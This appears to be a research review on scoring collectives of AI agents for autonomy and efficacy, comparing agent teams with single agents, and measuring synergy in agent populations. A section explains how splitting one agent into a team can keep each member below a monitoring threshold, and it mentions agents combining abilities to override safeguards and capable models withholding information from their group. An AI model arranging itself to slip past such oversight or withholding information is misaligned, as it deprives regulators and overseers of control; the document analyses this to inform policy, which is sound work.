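| Workers and reviewer | A.1, E.1 | A.1, E.1 |
| Deployment agent | A.1, E.2 | A.1, E.2 |
| All seven as a unit | A.2, E.2 | A.4, E.3 |

Connecting the agents doesn't change the members' autonomy levels, because the scale doesn't distinguish a human principal from an AI one, or their efficacy levels, because each agent keeps the same permissions. But when the agents run separately, people direct nearly all of the work, and only the deployment agent makes lasting changes. Once they are connected, the workers' code reaches customers without needing human approval.

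The argument doesn't depend on the seven unconnected agents, which arguably aren't a collective at all. Suppose the coding team keeps every link, but the reviewer's report goes to a human who decides on each release. The lead agent still needs approval for releases and the reviewer still does one fixed job, so their levels don't change, but the team drops from A.4 to A.3. The simulated countries that Jørgensen and colleagues studied also support the same premise, since changing only the voting mechanism changed how well a model that treats each country as a single agent predicted the results.

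A rule may still be correct for every collective with a particular arrangement. For example, the "highest" rule may well work for goal complexity whenever one agent holds the whole plan. But the assessor has to know the arrangement to know that the rule applies.

### Scoring the members in context

The most natural reply is that the members' levels differed, because a profile depends on the deployment. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that building an agent into a service with hundreds of millions of users sharply increases its efficacy. On this view, a worker whose code reaches customers has more efficacy than one whose code disappears every evening. If the worker in the team gets E.3, the "highest" rule correctly gives the team E.3 too.

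To give the worker E.3, however, the assessor had to follow the worker's code through the lead agent, the reviewer and the deployment agent to the live service. That route depends on how the team is arranged, so the assessor has in effect worked out the team's level first and then assigned it to a member.

Including some context in members' scores doesn't avoid the problem. Grading members by their roles already includes some of the arrangement, because a role includes who directs the member, but A.1 only records that there is a principal. An assessor could add another fact about the arrangement with a label, such as "A.1 under a human" or "A.1 under an AI system", and a rule could then tell the separate agents from the connected ones. But the scores would still omit other facts, such as which agents can pass customers' data to each other, and each omission allows a new pair of collectives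 that the rule can't distinguish.

Full context also has a practical drawback. If everyone who contributes to a release gets E.3, all seven members do, and readers can no longer tell from the grades that an operator could stop the team's releases by withdrawing the deployment agent's permission. Grading members by what their own roles allow keeps that information.

### What group attitudes suggest

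List and Pettit's work on group judgements raises a parallel question: whether what a group believes depends only on what its members believe. List's *Three kinds of collective attitudes* uses the term "aggregate attitude" for a summary of members' attitudes, such as the majority view in an opinion poll. An aggregate attitude depends on the members' views about the same question and on the rule chosen for combining them. List cites the political scientist William Riker, who argued that there is no "will of the people" apart from the voting procedure that produces it.

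An average autonomy level is a summary of this kind. An observer can calculate it for any set of agents, even agents that have never interacted, and it need not affect anything they do.

List contrasts aggregate attitudes with corporate attitudes, which a group holds as an agent in its own right. A group's corporate attitude on one question can depend on its members' views about other questions, as when a committee derives its conclusion from votes on the premises. Similarly, the coding team's efficacy depends on the range of code its workers can write as well as on what each member can change by itself.

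This suggests a less restrictive rule that calculates each of the collective's levels from the members' whole profiles. It still fails for the seven agents, because their goal complexity and generality could also be the same whether or not anyone connects them. The committee's conclusion follows from its members' complete views only because the voting procedure is fixed. A rule for teams would likewise need a fixed arrangement of the members.

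Rules that use only the members' levels fail, but a rule that uses more information might work. *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) similarly criticises List and Pettit for moving too quickly from the claim that a group's view on one proposition depends on its members' views on other propositions to the claim that nobody can predict facts about the group from facts about its members.

*What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?* (Flanagan 2017) gives an example of how more information helps. When a group's majority views conflict, its members can vote again on which view to give up. List and Pettit officially treat this "straw-vote procedure" as different from a rule, but Flanagan points out that their own example is a rule with the extra vote as an input.

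Flanagan also argues that people can identify a group's intention only through a rule, because a group can't report its intentions as a person can. This would count against scoring a collective directly if assessors relied on agents' self-reports, but they can score autonomy and efficacy without them. They can count how often people intervene and examine what the system changed, for a team as well as for a single agent.

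Even for beliefs, observing the collective directly can give a different answer from summarising its members. List describes prediction markets, where a contract might pay $1 if a candidate wins. A price of 60 cents suggests a collective belief that the candidate has a 60% chance. A survey of the same people might produce a different figure, because the best-informed have the most reason to trade.

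### Adding the arrangement

The simplest way to add the arrangement is to let it determine the formula. Suppose people outside a collective supervise all its members, and the collective has two separate lines of work. One line passes through agents with autonomy levels *a*, *b* and *c*, and the other through agents with levels *d* and *e*. If each line is as autonomous as its least autonomous member, and the collective is as autonomous as its freest line, then its level is

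max(min(*a*, *b*, *c*), min(*d*, *e*)).

With levels 4, 4 and 2 in one line and 3 and 3 in the other, the collective is at level 3. The formula uses only "higher of" and "lower of", so it still works if the levels are relabelled. For the same reason, the result is always one member's level, so no formula of this kind can produce the coding team's A.4 from members at 3 and 1.

To get that result, the assessor needs facts that the levels leave out. For autonomy, the assessor can list the critical decisions and follow the chain of approval for each to find out who has the final say. If any chain ends with a human, the team is at most A.3. If humans only step in when something goes wrong, it is at A.4. For efficacy, the assessor can follow each route by which the members' work reaches the outside world and judge how much the work could change there.

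This works for the coding team, but it doesn't use the members' levels. The assessor can calculate the team's score from who decides what and which permissions combine. The levels are still useful for describing the members.

One advantage of deriving levels from the arrangement is that an assessor can do it from a design, before the system runs. But the design may be wrong about how the agents are linked. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were supposed to work in isolation, so an assessor using the design would have graded them separately.

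### Scoring the collective directly

Direct scoring avoids this problem because the assessor observes the assembled system. The assessor may not need to see inside it. Wang and colleagues describe the black-box principle from cybernetics, which holds that a rich enough record of a system's inputs and outputs can replace knowledge of its structure if the tests can distinguish its different responses.

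That record may have to be long. Suppose a team needs human help in one task out of 200. An assessor who runs 100 tasks has a 61% chance of seeing no requests for help, and could easily conclude that the team never needs any. The assessor would have to run 598 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one request. For efficacy, the record is also a poor guide to what a team could do, because the team may have a dangerous permission that it hasn't used yet.

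The assessor may also need to repeat the work whenever the arrangement changes. Seven agents have 42 possible one-way links, which allow over four trillion patterns of links. Operators will use only a handful of these, but a reliable way of deriving levels would still save a lot of testing.

Assessors may also disagree about a system's level, because the level descriptions contain phrases open to interpretation, such as "critical determinations" and "substantial and enduring change". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call for measurable indices but report no test of whether two assessors would give the same system the same level. Such a test should account for agreement by chance. Suppose two assessors grade 50 teams, each gives A.3 to half and A.4 to the other half, and they agree on 30. If they had assigned those levels at random, they would have agreed on about 25. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure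 that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, would be only (30 − 25)/(50 − 25) = 0.2.

Calculating a collective's level from its members' levels wouldn't prevent disagreement between assessors either. If two assessors independently have an 80% chance of agreeing on each of seven members, they have only a 21% chance of agreeing on all seven. The problem is worse if each company grades its own agent by its own standards, because one company's 3 may be another's 2. Marichal and Mesiar report that when each member's scale can be relabelled separately, even taking the highest score is no longer meaningful. If the scales have no fixed end points, the only rules left depend on one member's score alone or ignore all the scores.

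A sensible compromise is for the assessor to derive the levels from the design and then test the assembled system, concentrating on cases where the design suggests that a human should step in. If the results differ, either the tests missed something or the agents have links that aren't in the design.

### Dividing a system to stay below a threshold

The choice of method matters for any law that imposes duties based on an agent's level. Suppose a law requires continuous monitoring of every agent at or above A.4 or E.3. It would cover a single agent that plans, writes, approves and releases software without a human. The developer could replace that agent with the coding team, whose members reach at most A.3 and E.2, and the law would no longer apply. The software could be the same, and there would be no more human involvement than before.

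Some thresholds are easier to avoid than others:

- **Autonomy:** the developer can make agents supervise one another, which lowers each member's level without involving a human.
- **Efficacy:** the developer can let some agents prepare changes and another put them into effect.
- **Generality:** the developer can replace one broad agent with specialists and a router.
- **Goal complexity:** this is harder, because some agent usually has to hold the whole plan. A threshold at GC.4 would still cover the coding team's lead agent.

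This can happen even when developers aren't trying to avoid the law. A model's limited context window is often reason enough to divide the work among agents. Jørgensen and colleagues mention that agents could combine individually harmless abilities to override safeguards and carry out a cyberattack. Checking each agent separately against a threshold wouldn't reveal this risk.

Lawmakers could apply the threshold to the assembled system, but they would have to specify who grades it. If seven companies supply one agent each, each company may be unaware of the other six. The duty to grade the system would more naturally fall on whoever connects the agents, but there may be no such person when agents with different owners find each other on an open market.

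Dividing a system can also make it safer. An agent that needs a separate reviewer to release its code is easier to contain than one that can release it alone, particularly if the reviewer makes different mistakes from the agent. Developers would get no credit for this under a law based only on the collective's level. Lawmakers could instead set the basic duties by that level and relax some of them where the developer has shown that its checks work.

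### Better answers at the same levels

By contrast, voting can improve the panel's answers a lot without raising any of its levels. If each of its nine copies is right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 70% when they always make the same errors. On questions that each copy gets right only 40% of the time, voting lowers accuracy to about 27% even if the errors are independent.

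More accurate answers don't give the panel more autonomy, because a human still has to confirm them. The panel's goal is no more complex than a single copy's, and its answers still affect the world only through the person who reads them. Generality is a possible exception. If an assessor required 80% accuracy to count a subject as mastered, a panel at 90% would pass in subjects where a single copy at 70% would fail.

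Nearly every rule in the list also gives the panel a different level from the one it gets when scored directly. If each copy is at A.4, the highest, lowest, median and average levels are all A.4, and so is any weighted average, but the panel scored directly is at A.3.

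## How agent teams perform against single agents

Most experiments on agent teams measure how often a team completes a set of tasks. Success rates are relevant to goal complexity, generality and long-term planning, because a team that succeeds where a single agent fails may be pursuing harder goals, covering more kinds of work or following longer plans. They provide little evidence about autonomy, because neither teams nor single agents usually get human help on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks).

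The meaning of a team's success rate depends partly on whether the comparison is with its average member, its best member working alone, or a single agent with the team's whole computing budget. The single agent in such tests usually gets the whole task and every tool, so a team can do better than its members do in their assigned roles and still do worse than one of them working alone.

### One agent and four kinds of team

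*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks. It used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the main comparison, every agent in a team ran on the same model as the single agent, with the same tools and task prompts. Each team had three agents, and two of the four kinds also had a lead agent.

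| Arrangement | How the agents work | Average turns per task | Tokens per success, compared with a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 7.2 | 1 |
| Independent | Each agent works alone, and the system joins their outputs without comparing them | 11.4 | 1.6 times |
| Decentralised | The agents debate until they agree or run out of rounds | 26.1 | 2.8 times |
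| Centralised | A lead agent divides the task, then checks and combines the results | 27.7 | 3.1 times |
| Hybrid | As in centralised teams, but the workers can also message one another | 44.3 | 5.0 times |

The independent teams aren't like the panel, because nobody counts votes or picks the best answer.

Kim and colleagues report that they matched the total number of reasoning tokens used by teams and single agents, at about 4,800 per attempt, by giving each team member fewer steps. Other figures in the paper cast doubt on this. A single agent could take at most 10 steps, while the three agents in a decentralised team could take 27 between them. Single agents and centralised teams also had almost the same average success rate (46.6% and 46.3%), so with equal token use they would have needed about the same number of tokens per success, but the centralised teams needed three times as many.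 If the teams did use more computation, their gains over single agents are less impressive and their losses are worse.

The results varied enormously between benchmarks. The changes in the table are relative to the single agent's success rate, averaged over models.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent: questions for an entry-level analyst | 34.9% | Centralised, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
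| BrowseComp-Plus: finding information across websites | 31.8% | Decentralised, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
| Workbench: office tasks | 62.9% | Decentralised, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
| Terminal-Bench: command-line tasks | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Centralised, −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software faults | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| PlanCraft: making items in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

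Across all six benchmarks, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average, but results differed between tasks. Financial analysis splits naturally because one agent can read regulatory news while another searches company filings and a third looks at operations, before the lead agent combines their findings. In PlanCraft, each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, one to check the inventory and one to craft, although only the last job needed doing.

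Suppose an assessor counts a kind of task as mastered at a 50% success rate, the rate METR uses for its time horizons. All four kinds of team would pass in financial analysis and fail in PlanCraft, and the single agent would do the opposite. Turning an agent into a team can therefore widen or narrow the range of tasks a system can do, even when every member runs on the same model.

### Saturation

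Kim and colleagues argue that teams stop helping once a single agent is good enough, because there is little left to gain and coordination still has a cost. They base this on an equation that they fitted to all 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark. If *P* is the single agent's success rate, in standard deviations from the average, and *n* is the number of agents, the part of the equation that sets the threshold is

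(0.040 − 0.236*P*) × log(1 + *n*).

Adding agents helps when the bracket is positive, which happens when *P* is below 0.040/0.236, or about 0.17. Kim and colleagues translate this threshold into a success rate of about 45%.

The statistical support for saturation is weaker than Kim and colleagues suggest. The 260 results come from only six benchmarks, and results from the same benchmark tend to be similar. When they allow for this, the p-value of the −0.236 term (the chance of an effect at least this large if there were really none) rises from 0.004 to 0.105. They still call saturation their most robust finding, because the single agent's success rate remains significant as a separate term. But that term's coefficient is positive, meaning that systems of all kinds do better where single agents do well, which isn't evidence of saturation. A related term, which links higher single-agent success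 to larger losses from error-prone arrangements, gives some support. It remains significant after allowing for the shared benchmarks, but not after correcting for the number of terms tested.

The 45% threshold also correctly predicted whether teams would help in 15 of 16 cases (94%) on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. The published scores reproduce this figure if each single agent is compared with the best of its four teams. Picking the best of four makes a lucky win for the teams more likely, and each score comes from only 20 tasks. In three of the nine cases below the threshold, the best team won by a single task. If the average of the four teams is used instead, the threshold is right in 13 of the 16 cases.

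Three newer models provide better evidence. On BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5.2 succeeded 45% of the time alone and 48% in its best team. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash were weaker alone, at 36% and 34%, but reached 50% and 48% in teams. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), describes the threshold as a practical selection rule and not a universal principle. That seems right, because a low single-agent success rate doesn't guarantee a gain from using a team. Single agents had almost the same success rate on Finance Agent and Terminal-Bench, yet the best kind of team gained 80.8% on Finance Agent and 1.7% on Terminal-Bench.

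### Tools, errors and prediction

Kim and colleagues also report that coordination hurts performance more in tasks with many tools. Their evidence is a negative coefficient for efficiency multiplied by the number of tools, where efficiency means success relative to the number of turns. Its p-value rises from 0.002 to 0.205 when they allow for the shared benchmarks. The sign is also puzzling. Single agents are the most efficient, so a negative coefficient suggests that their advantage shrinks as the number of tools grows. The raw results don't support the claim either. In Workbench, which has 16 tools, decentralised teams did slightly better than single agents. In PlanCraft, which has four, every kind of team did much worse, probably because its steps have a fixed order.

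They describe errors as a third drawback, and estimate that independent teams amplify them 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These numbers come from counting tokens in the agents' records and measure extra work caused by failures, not failed tasks. Independent teams failed at 63% of tasks and single agents at 53%, a ratio of only 1.2. It is still plausible that centralised teams amplify errors less than independent ones, because a lead agent can catch a mistake before it reaches the final answer. Agents in centralised teams left out previously established information at a rate of 8.3%, compared with 24.1% in independent teams. But more communication can also add errors. Misread messages and conflicting assignments, which a single agent can't have, occurred at a rate of 1.8% in centralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid ones.

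The full equation has 20 parameters and explains about 37% of the variation in results that the researchers held back when fitting it. An equation with only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%, so measuring how the agents coordinate adds very little. The full equation picks the best arrangement in 87% of held-back cases from the same benchmarks. For the three newer models, however, it always picked hybrid teams, and other kinds of team did better each time.

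### How teams fail

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied the records of agent teams working on programming, mathematics and general tasks to learn what went wrong, which success rates don't show. The seven systems they tested failed between 41% and 86.7% of the time.

Six experts read 150 records, which averaged over 15,000 lines each, and listed the types of failure they saw. Three of the experts then labelled the same records separately, five at a time, and revised the definitions whenever they disagreed. By the final rounds, Cohen's kappa had reached 0.88, which is high agreement, though on few records and among people who had helped write the definitions. OpenAI's o1 model then labelled a full set of 1,642 records. In a comparison with expert labels, it found 77% of the failures the experts had found, and 83% of the failures it reported were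 correct.

The resulting taxonomy has 14 failure types in three categories. Each share below is a fraction of all labelled failures, not of failed tasks.

| Category | Share | Most common types |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating steps (15.7%); not noticing that the task is complete (12.4%); ignoring the task's requirements (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Acting differently from one's own reasoning (13.2%); drifting off the task (7.4%); guessing instead of asking (6.8%) |
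| Verification | 24% | Checking incorrectly (9.1%); checking too little or not at all (8.2%); stopping too early (6.2%) |

The exact shares deserve little weight, because *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) quotes older figures (42%, 37% and 21%) from the same project.

The taxonomy also can't show how many failures come from using several agents, because Cemri and colleagues labelled no single-agent runs for comparison. A single agent can also repeat steps, fail to notice that it has finished, or act inconsistently with its own reasoning, and these three types of failure make up 41% of those labelled.

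ChatDev is a system whose agents play roles in a software company. In one run, an agent ended a conversation without the agreement of the "CEO" agent. In experiments with the system, giving the CEO the final say contributed to a 9.4% rise in the success rate. Checking the program against the overall objective, instead of checking only details such as whether the code compiles, raised it by 15.6%. The underlying model stayed the same, so the gains came from changes to the agents' arrangement and instructions.

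The taxonomy fits teams like the coding team better than it fits a market. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that have different principals and keep some information private. Each of these agents holds its own context, so repeated steps, the most common failure type in Cemri and colleagues' data, don't arise in the same form. Other failures require separate principals or private information, so they occur only in this setting.

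### Anthropic's research system

The best-known result in favour of teams comes from Anthropic, an AI developer. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes a lead agent running on Claude Opus 4 that divided questions among workers running on the less powerful Claude Sonnet 4. This team outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research test. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 share index. The team split the list among its workers and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

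The team therefore beat its best member working alone. The absolute size of the gain is unclear, since a rise from 20% to 38% and one from 45% to 86% would both be improvements of about 90%. The test was also internal, so outsiders can't repeat it.

Anthropic didn't give the team and the single Opus 4 agent equal budgets, and it says teams work mainly because they help spend enough tokens on a problem. In its analysis of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, token use alone accounted for 80% of the variance in performance. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic for the figure that agents use 15 times as many tokens, but they don't specify the baseline, so it's unclear from the figure how many more tokens this team used than the single agent.

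The gain may still be useful to customers, because a single agent's context window limits how many tokens it can use well. It is weaker evidence of greater goal complexity, because a question like the one about board members splits into independent lookups.

### One agent with the team's budget

A single agent can use a team's budget by working for longer, or by attempting the task several times and choosing among the results. Cemri and colleagues note that teams often gain little over simple methods that use repeated attempts. Kim and colleagues cite Smit and colleagues, who found that debate between agents doesn't reliably beat sampling several answers from one model and taking the most common. The panel works the same way, so such studies use as their single-agent baseline what this report calls a collective.

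In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) built a team in which a coordinator assigns work to specialists, and compared it with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code on five web applications at nearly equal cost. Both ran on the same model, moonshot-v1-8k.

| | Team | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Required functions completed | 85.7% | 82.0% |
| Average tokens | 7,437 | 7,280 |
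| Average time | 214.5 seconds | 159.7 seconds |

The team did better on three applications, equally well on one and very slightly worse on one. With so few tasks, chance could easily explain the difference. One entry for token use is almost certainly wrong, because it lists only 1,174 tokens for over 800 lines of working code. Excluding that application, the budgets were still close, with the team using about 2% more tokens than Claude Code.

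The team's slowness is notable because speed is a common reason for dividing work. For example, *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng and Neubig, 2026) presents simultaneous work by several agents as a natural way to finish long software tasks on time.

Wu and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper by Tran and Kiela. According to its title, single agents outperform teams at "multi-hop reasoning" when both have equal budgets of thinking tokens. Multi-hop questions require linking several facts, for example to find where a certain book's author was born. Their steps depend on one another, as in PlanCraft's tasks, so one would expect a single agent to do better.

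Some teams perform worse than one of their members would alone. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two models working together did worse than one. The documentation site Mintlify has a summary of CooperBench, a benchmark for cooperation between coding agents, that puts the drop in success at about 50%.

Better models aren't necessarily better team members. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, a 2026 conference paper, describes tests in which agents were told to maximise the group's revenue and could help one another without losing anything themselves. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several capable models withheld information although they gained nothing by it. An assessor who ranked these two groups by model capability alone would have put them in the wrong order.

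### Larger teams

Communication grows faster than team size. Kim and colleagues estimate that the number of turns rises with roughly the 1.7th power of the number of agents, which would mean about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. They conclude that, with a fixed budget, each agent has too little left for its own reasoning once a team has more than three or four members. Their tests of teams with up to nine agents suggest a less definite limit. Teams using Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while decentralised teams using the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer.

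Wu and colleagues tested teams of one to 32 agents on eight web applications, using a Kimi K2 model. Tokens *per agent* fell at first, reached a minimum at around eight agents for most applications, and then rose. They call this minimum the empirical optimum, but total token use kept rising as teams grew. If four agents used 1,000 tokens each and eight used 900 each, the larger team would be more efficient by this measure while using 80% more tokens in total. The experiment also didn't measure whether larger teams built better applications, so it doesn't show that eight is the best team size.

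### Which comparison each study made

| Study | What the team competed against | Kind of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, main experiment | One agent running on the same model | Best member; equal budget intended |
| Kim and colleagues, mixed teams | A team made up of only the stronger model | None of the three |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 alone | Best member |
| Wu and colleagues, five applications | Claude Code running on the same model | Single agent with a nearly equal budget |
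| Wu and colleagues, up to 32 agents | Teams of other sizes, by token use | None of the three |
| Cemri and colleagues | Other versions of the same team | None of the three |
| *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* | The best possible group result | None of the three |

A team can beat its average member without also beating its best only if its members are unequal. Kim and colleagues built 13 such teams for BrowseComp-Plus, but compared them with teams that used only the stronger model. Mixed teams with a lead agent did 12.6 percentage points worse on average, and mixed teams that debated did 2.0 points better. In all three model families, teams with a weak lead agent and strong workers did slightly better than teams with a strong lead agent and weak workers. So the lead agent may determine how complex a goal a team can take on, but the workers can matter more for whether the team succeeds.

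Newer models now outperform all the models used in the main studies. Cemri and colleagues relied largely on GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's result is from mid-2025, and even the newer models in Kim and colleagues' follow-up are no longer at the frontier. The absolute success rates in these studies are therefore out of date, as are the exact team sizes at which performance stopped improving.

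It is less clear whether newer models would favor teams or single agents. If saturation is real, teams would add less on the same benchmarks as single agents get stronger, but harder tasks would bring success rates back below the threshold. Newer models may also coordinate better, since OpenAI now trains some of its models alongside other agents. Kim and colleagues gave every arrangement the same prompts and didn't tune them for teams, so their results may underestimate how well a carefully designed team could perform, even with the older models.

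## What populations of agents do that their members do not do alone

A team's success rate doesn't show how much its members' contributions depended on one another. A team of ten might succeed because one member knew the answer, or only because all ten contributions fit together. Information-theoretic measures can distinguish these cases by comparing how much an observer could learn about the outcome from each member separately and from several members together.

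### Synergy and redundancy

Two bits, each 0 or 1, are enough to show the difference:

- Suppose the outcome is the exclusive-or of two random bits, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. An observer who sees one bit learns nothing about the outcome, while an observer who sees both knows it exactly. This information is synergistic.
- Suppose both bits copy the outcome. An observer who sees either one knows the outcome, and the other adds nothing. This information is redundant.

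When the two workers in the coding team each pick a date format at random, they produce an exclusive-or by accident. Neither choice alone predicts whether their code will clash, but the two together determine it. The information about a clash is entirely synergistic, even though the workers aren't coordinating. Synergy therefore measures how information is spread across the parts of a system, which is different from how well those parts work together.

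Partial information decomposition, a method that Williams and Beer proposed in 2010, divides the information that two sources *X*₁ and *X*₂ carry about an outcome *Y* into four parts:

*I*(*X*₁, *X*₂; *Y*) = redundant + unique to *X*₁ + unique to *X*₂ + synergistic.

Unique information is available from one source and not the other. The exclusive-or and the two copies each provide 1 bit in total, all of it synergistic in the first case and redundant in the second. Redundancy makes a system robust because an observer who loses one copy still knows the outcome, while one who loses a bit of the exclusive-or knows nothing about the outcome.

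### Ten agents and a hidden number

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) looked for synergy in groups of ten agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In each round, every agent chose a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group won if the numbers added up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate and didn't know the size of their group. They learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

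Agents that all reason alike get stuck in this game. If the target is 87 and all ten guess 8, the total is 80. If they all then guess 9, it is 90. To reach 87, three agents could stay at 8 while seven move to 9, but nobody can tell them which ones should move.

Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions:

- In the plain condition, agents got the rules and advice to use binary search, which means guessing the middle of the remaining range.
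- In the persona condition, each agent also got an invented identity, such as a Serbian quantum computing engineer who likes classical music.
- In the think-about-others condition, agents got a persona and an instruction to consider what the others might guess and to complement them.

For each pair of agents, Riedl estimated how much synergistic information their current guesses carried about their next guesses, and took the median over all pairs. He also compared how well the group's error (its total minus the target) predicted its next error with how well the ten guesses predicted it separately:

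*S* = *I*(*V*; *V*′) − [*I*(*X*₁; *V*′) + … + *I*(*X*₁₀; *V*′)],

where *V* is the current error, *V*′ is the next one, and *X*₁ to *X*₁₀ are the agents' guesses. A positive *S* suggests synergy. A negative *S* is inconclusive, because the formula subtracts shared information once for every agent that has it. A further test measured how well the guesses of three agents together predicted the group's next error.

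Such estimates tend to be too high when data are scarce, and each game yields only a short series of guesses. In his main analysis, Riedl therefore reduced each guess to "high" or "low" and compared the results with those from shuffled copies of the data. One shuffle swapped guesses among the agents within a round, which keeps the total but breaks any lasting roles. Another reordered short blocks of rounds, which breaks longer-term links. He also removed steady trends. In the strictest control, he measured how far the agents departed from a simulated agent that performs binary search and ignores everyone else.

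| Result | Plain | Persona | Think about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant synergy between pairs | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Group error predicts itself better than separate guesses do (p-value) | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Three agents together predict the next error (p-value) | 0.97 | 0.85 | < 0.001 |
| Synergy between pairs beyond simple binary search (p-value) | 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.025 |

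The last row matters most, because the rules of the game create synergy by themselves. The feedback depends on the sum of all ten guesses, which no single guess reveals. Agents that follow the feedback therefore respond to that sum, even if they never think about one another. This could explain the synergy in the first two rows without any coordination.

Only the think-about-others groups passed the strictest control, which used three categories of guess instead of two, and the evidence for them is fragile. When Riedl kept the three categories but removed only steady trends, the think-about-others groups failed (p = 0.99) and the other two conditions passed. He attributes the failure to sparse data. Given how many tests he ran, a p-value of 0.025 is suggestive at best. The evidence in the second row is also weaker than its p-values make it look. In a separate test of the same measure, only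 about 3.5% of individual groups were significant at the 5% level, fewer than expected by chance, so the result depends on pooling the groups.

The third row shows a clearer result. When agents thought about the others, a few members' guesses predicted the group's behaviour better. Three agents predicted the next error no better than the best pair among them, so the groups seem to have relied on alignment between pairs rather than anything more complex. In a separate statistical model, more groups had agents with distinct habits in the persona condition than in the plain one, and more still in the think-about-others condition.

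None of this made a significant difference to how often groups won. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success alone, but Riedl found that their interaction did (β = 0.24, p = 0.014), with each raising the estimated benefit of the other by about 27%. He interprets redundancy as agreement on the goal and synergy as complementary roles, both of which a group needs. To avoid giving slow groups more time to develop synergy, he measured it over the first ten rounds and reweighted the data to account for the 23% of groups that had already finished. The link is still a correlation. A test of whether thinking about others raised success by raising synergy narrowly missed significance (p = 0.053).

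Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, using 100 groups per condition. Adding the think-about-others instruction to personas raised the success rate for one model from 59% to 61% and lowered it for the other three. Agents running on Qwen3, a reasoning model, sometimes got stuck in loops. When an agent had learned that 8 was too low and 9 was too high, it treated the feedback as contradictory instead of concluding that the others had changed their guesses. Riedl had to tell these agents to repeat their last guess if they were re-evaluating it more than once.

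The experiment doesn't show that a group can do more than one agent, nor did Riedl set out to show this. A single agent that chose the total itself could find any number from 0 to 500 in at most nine guesses. The results are most relevant to goal-directedness among the dimensions of agenticness, because a group that settles into a stable pattern may be easier to predict from its objective. But every agent already had the objective of helping the group reach the number. The groups' autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality would be the same in all three conditions.

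### Whether claims of emergence should rest on decomposition

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, argue for using information decomposition much more widely. Researchers speak of "synergy" when a team outperforms independent agents, when parts of one model interact, and when a human and an AI system succeed together where each fails alone. Without a common criterion, nobody can compare these claims or properly dispute them. Riedl and Rosas propose that a system's behaviour is emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about task-relevant outcomes.

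This gives sceptics something to test. It also distinguishes agents that all do the same thing from agents whose different contributions depend on one another, though people might call both integration. Identical agents acting in lockstep can provide only redundant information, however many there are.

But the criterion is easy to meet. Suppose two copies from the panel answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 70% of the time with independent errors. One answer carries about 0.12 bits of information about the truth, and two carry 0.22. A common rule sets redundancy equal to the smaller amount of information that either source carries alone, so it counts the extra 0.10 bits as synergy. Calling this emergence is hard to justify, because the second copy only repeated the first one's work with independent errors.

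The rule is also a choice, because the decomposition has four unknown parts but only three equations. Suppose a team releases code only if two reviewers approve, and each approves at random half the time. Their decisions together provide 0.81 bits of information about the release, and each alone provides 0.31. Under the common rule, 0.50 bits are synergistic. Riedl and Rosas also describe a measure of how much one could disclose about the outcome without revealing anything about either decision by itself. Under that measure, the synergy is 0.31 bits. The probabilities are known exactly in this example, so more data wouldn't resolve the difference.

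Riedl and Rosas acknowledge other limits. The analyst has to decide what counts as a part, which outcome matters and how far ahead to predict. Full decomposition is intractable for six or more sources, which rules it out for the coding team's seven members and the panel's nine. Researchers can analyse pairs or triplets instead, but may then miss synergy among more agents. Riedl and Rosas recommend reporting all such choices and checking whether other reasonable ones give the same result. Observed synergy also doesn't establish a cause. Riedl assigned prompts to groups at random, so he can attribute differences between conditions to the prompts, but he couldn't assign synergy at random.

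For grading, decomposition is most useful as a check on whether separate assessments of members miss something, but it doesn't indicate which dimension the missing information concerns. For example, the clashing date formats contain a full bit of synergy but don't raise the level on any dimension.

### How populations settle on a name

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) studied a population of 24 agents that reached agreement without anyone organising it. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if they picked the same letter and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent had a record of its last five interactions, but its instructions didn't mention that it belonged to a population.

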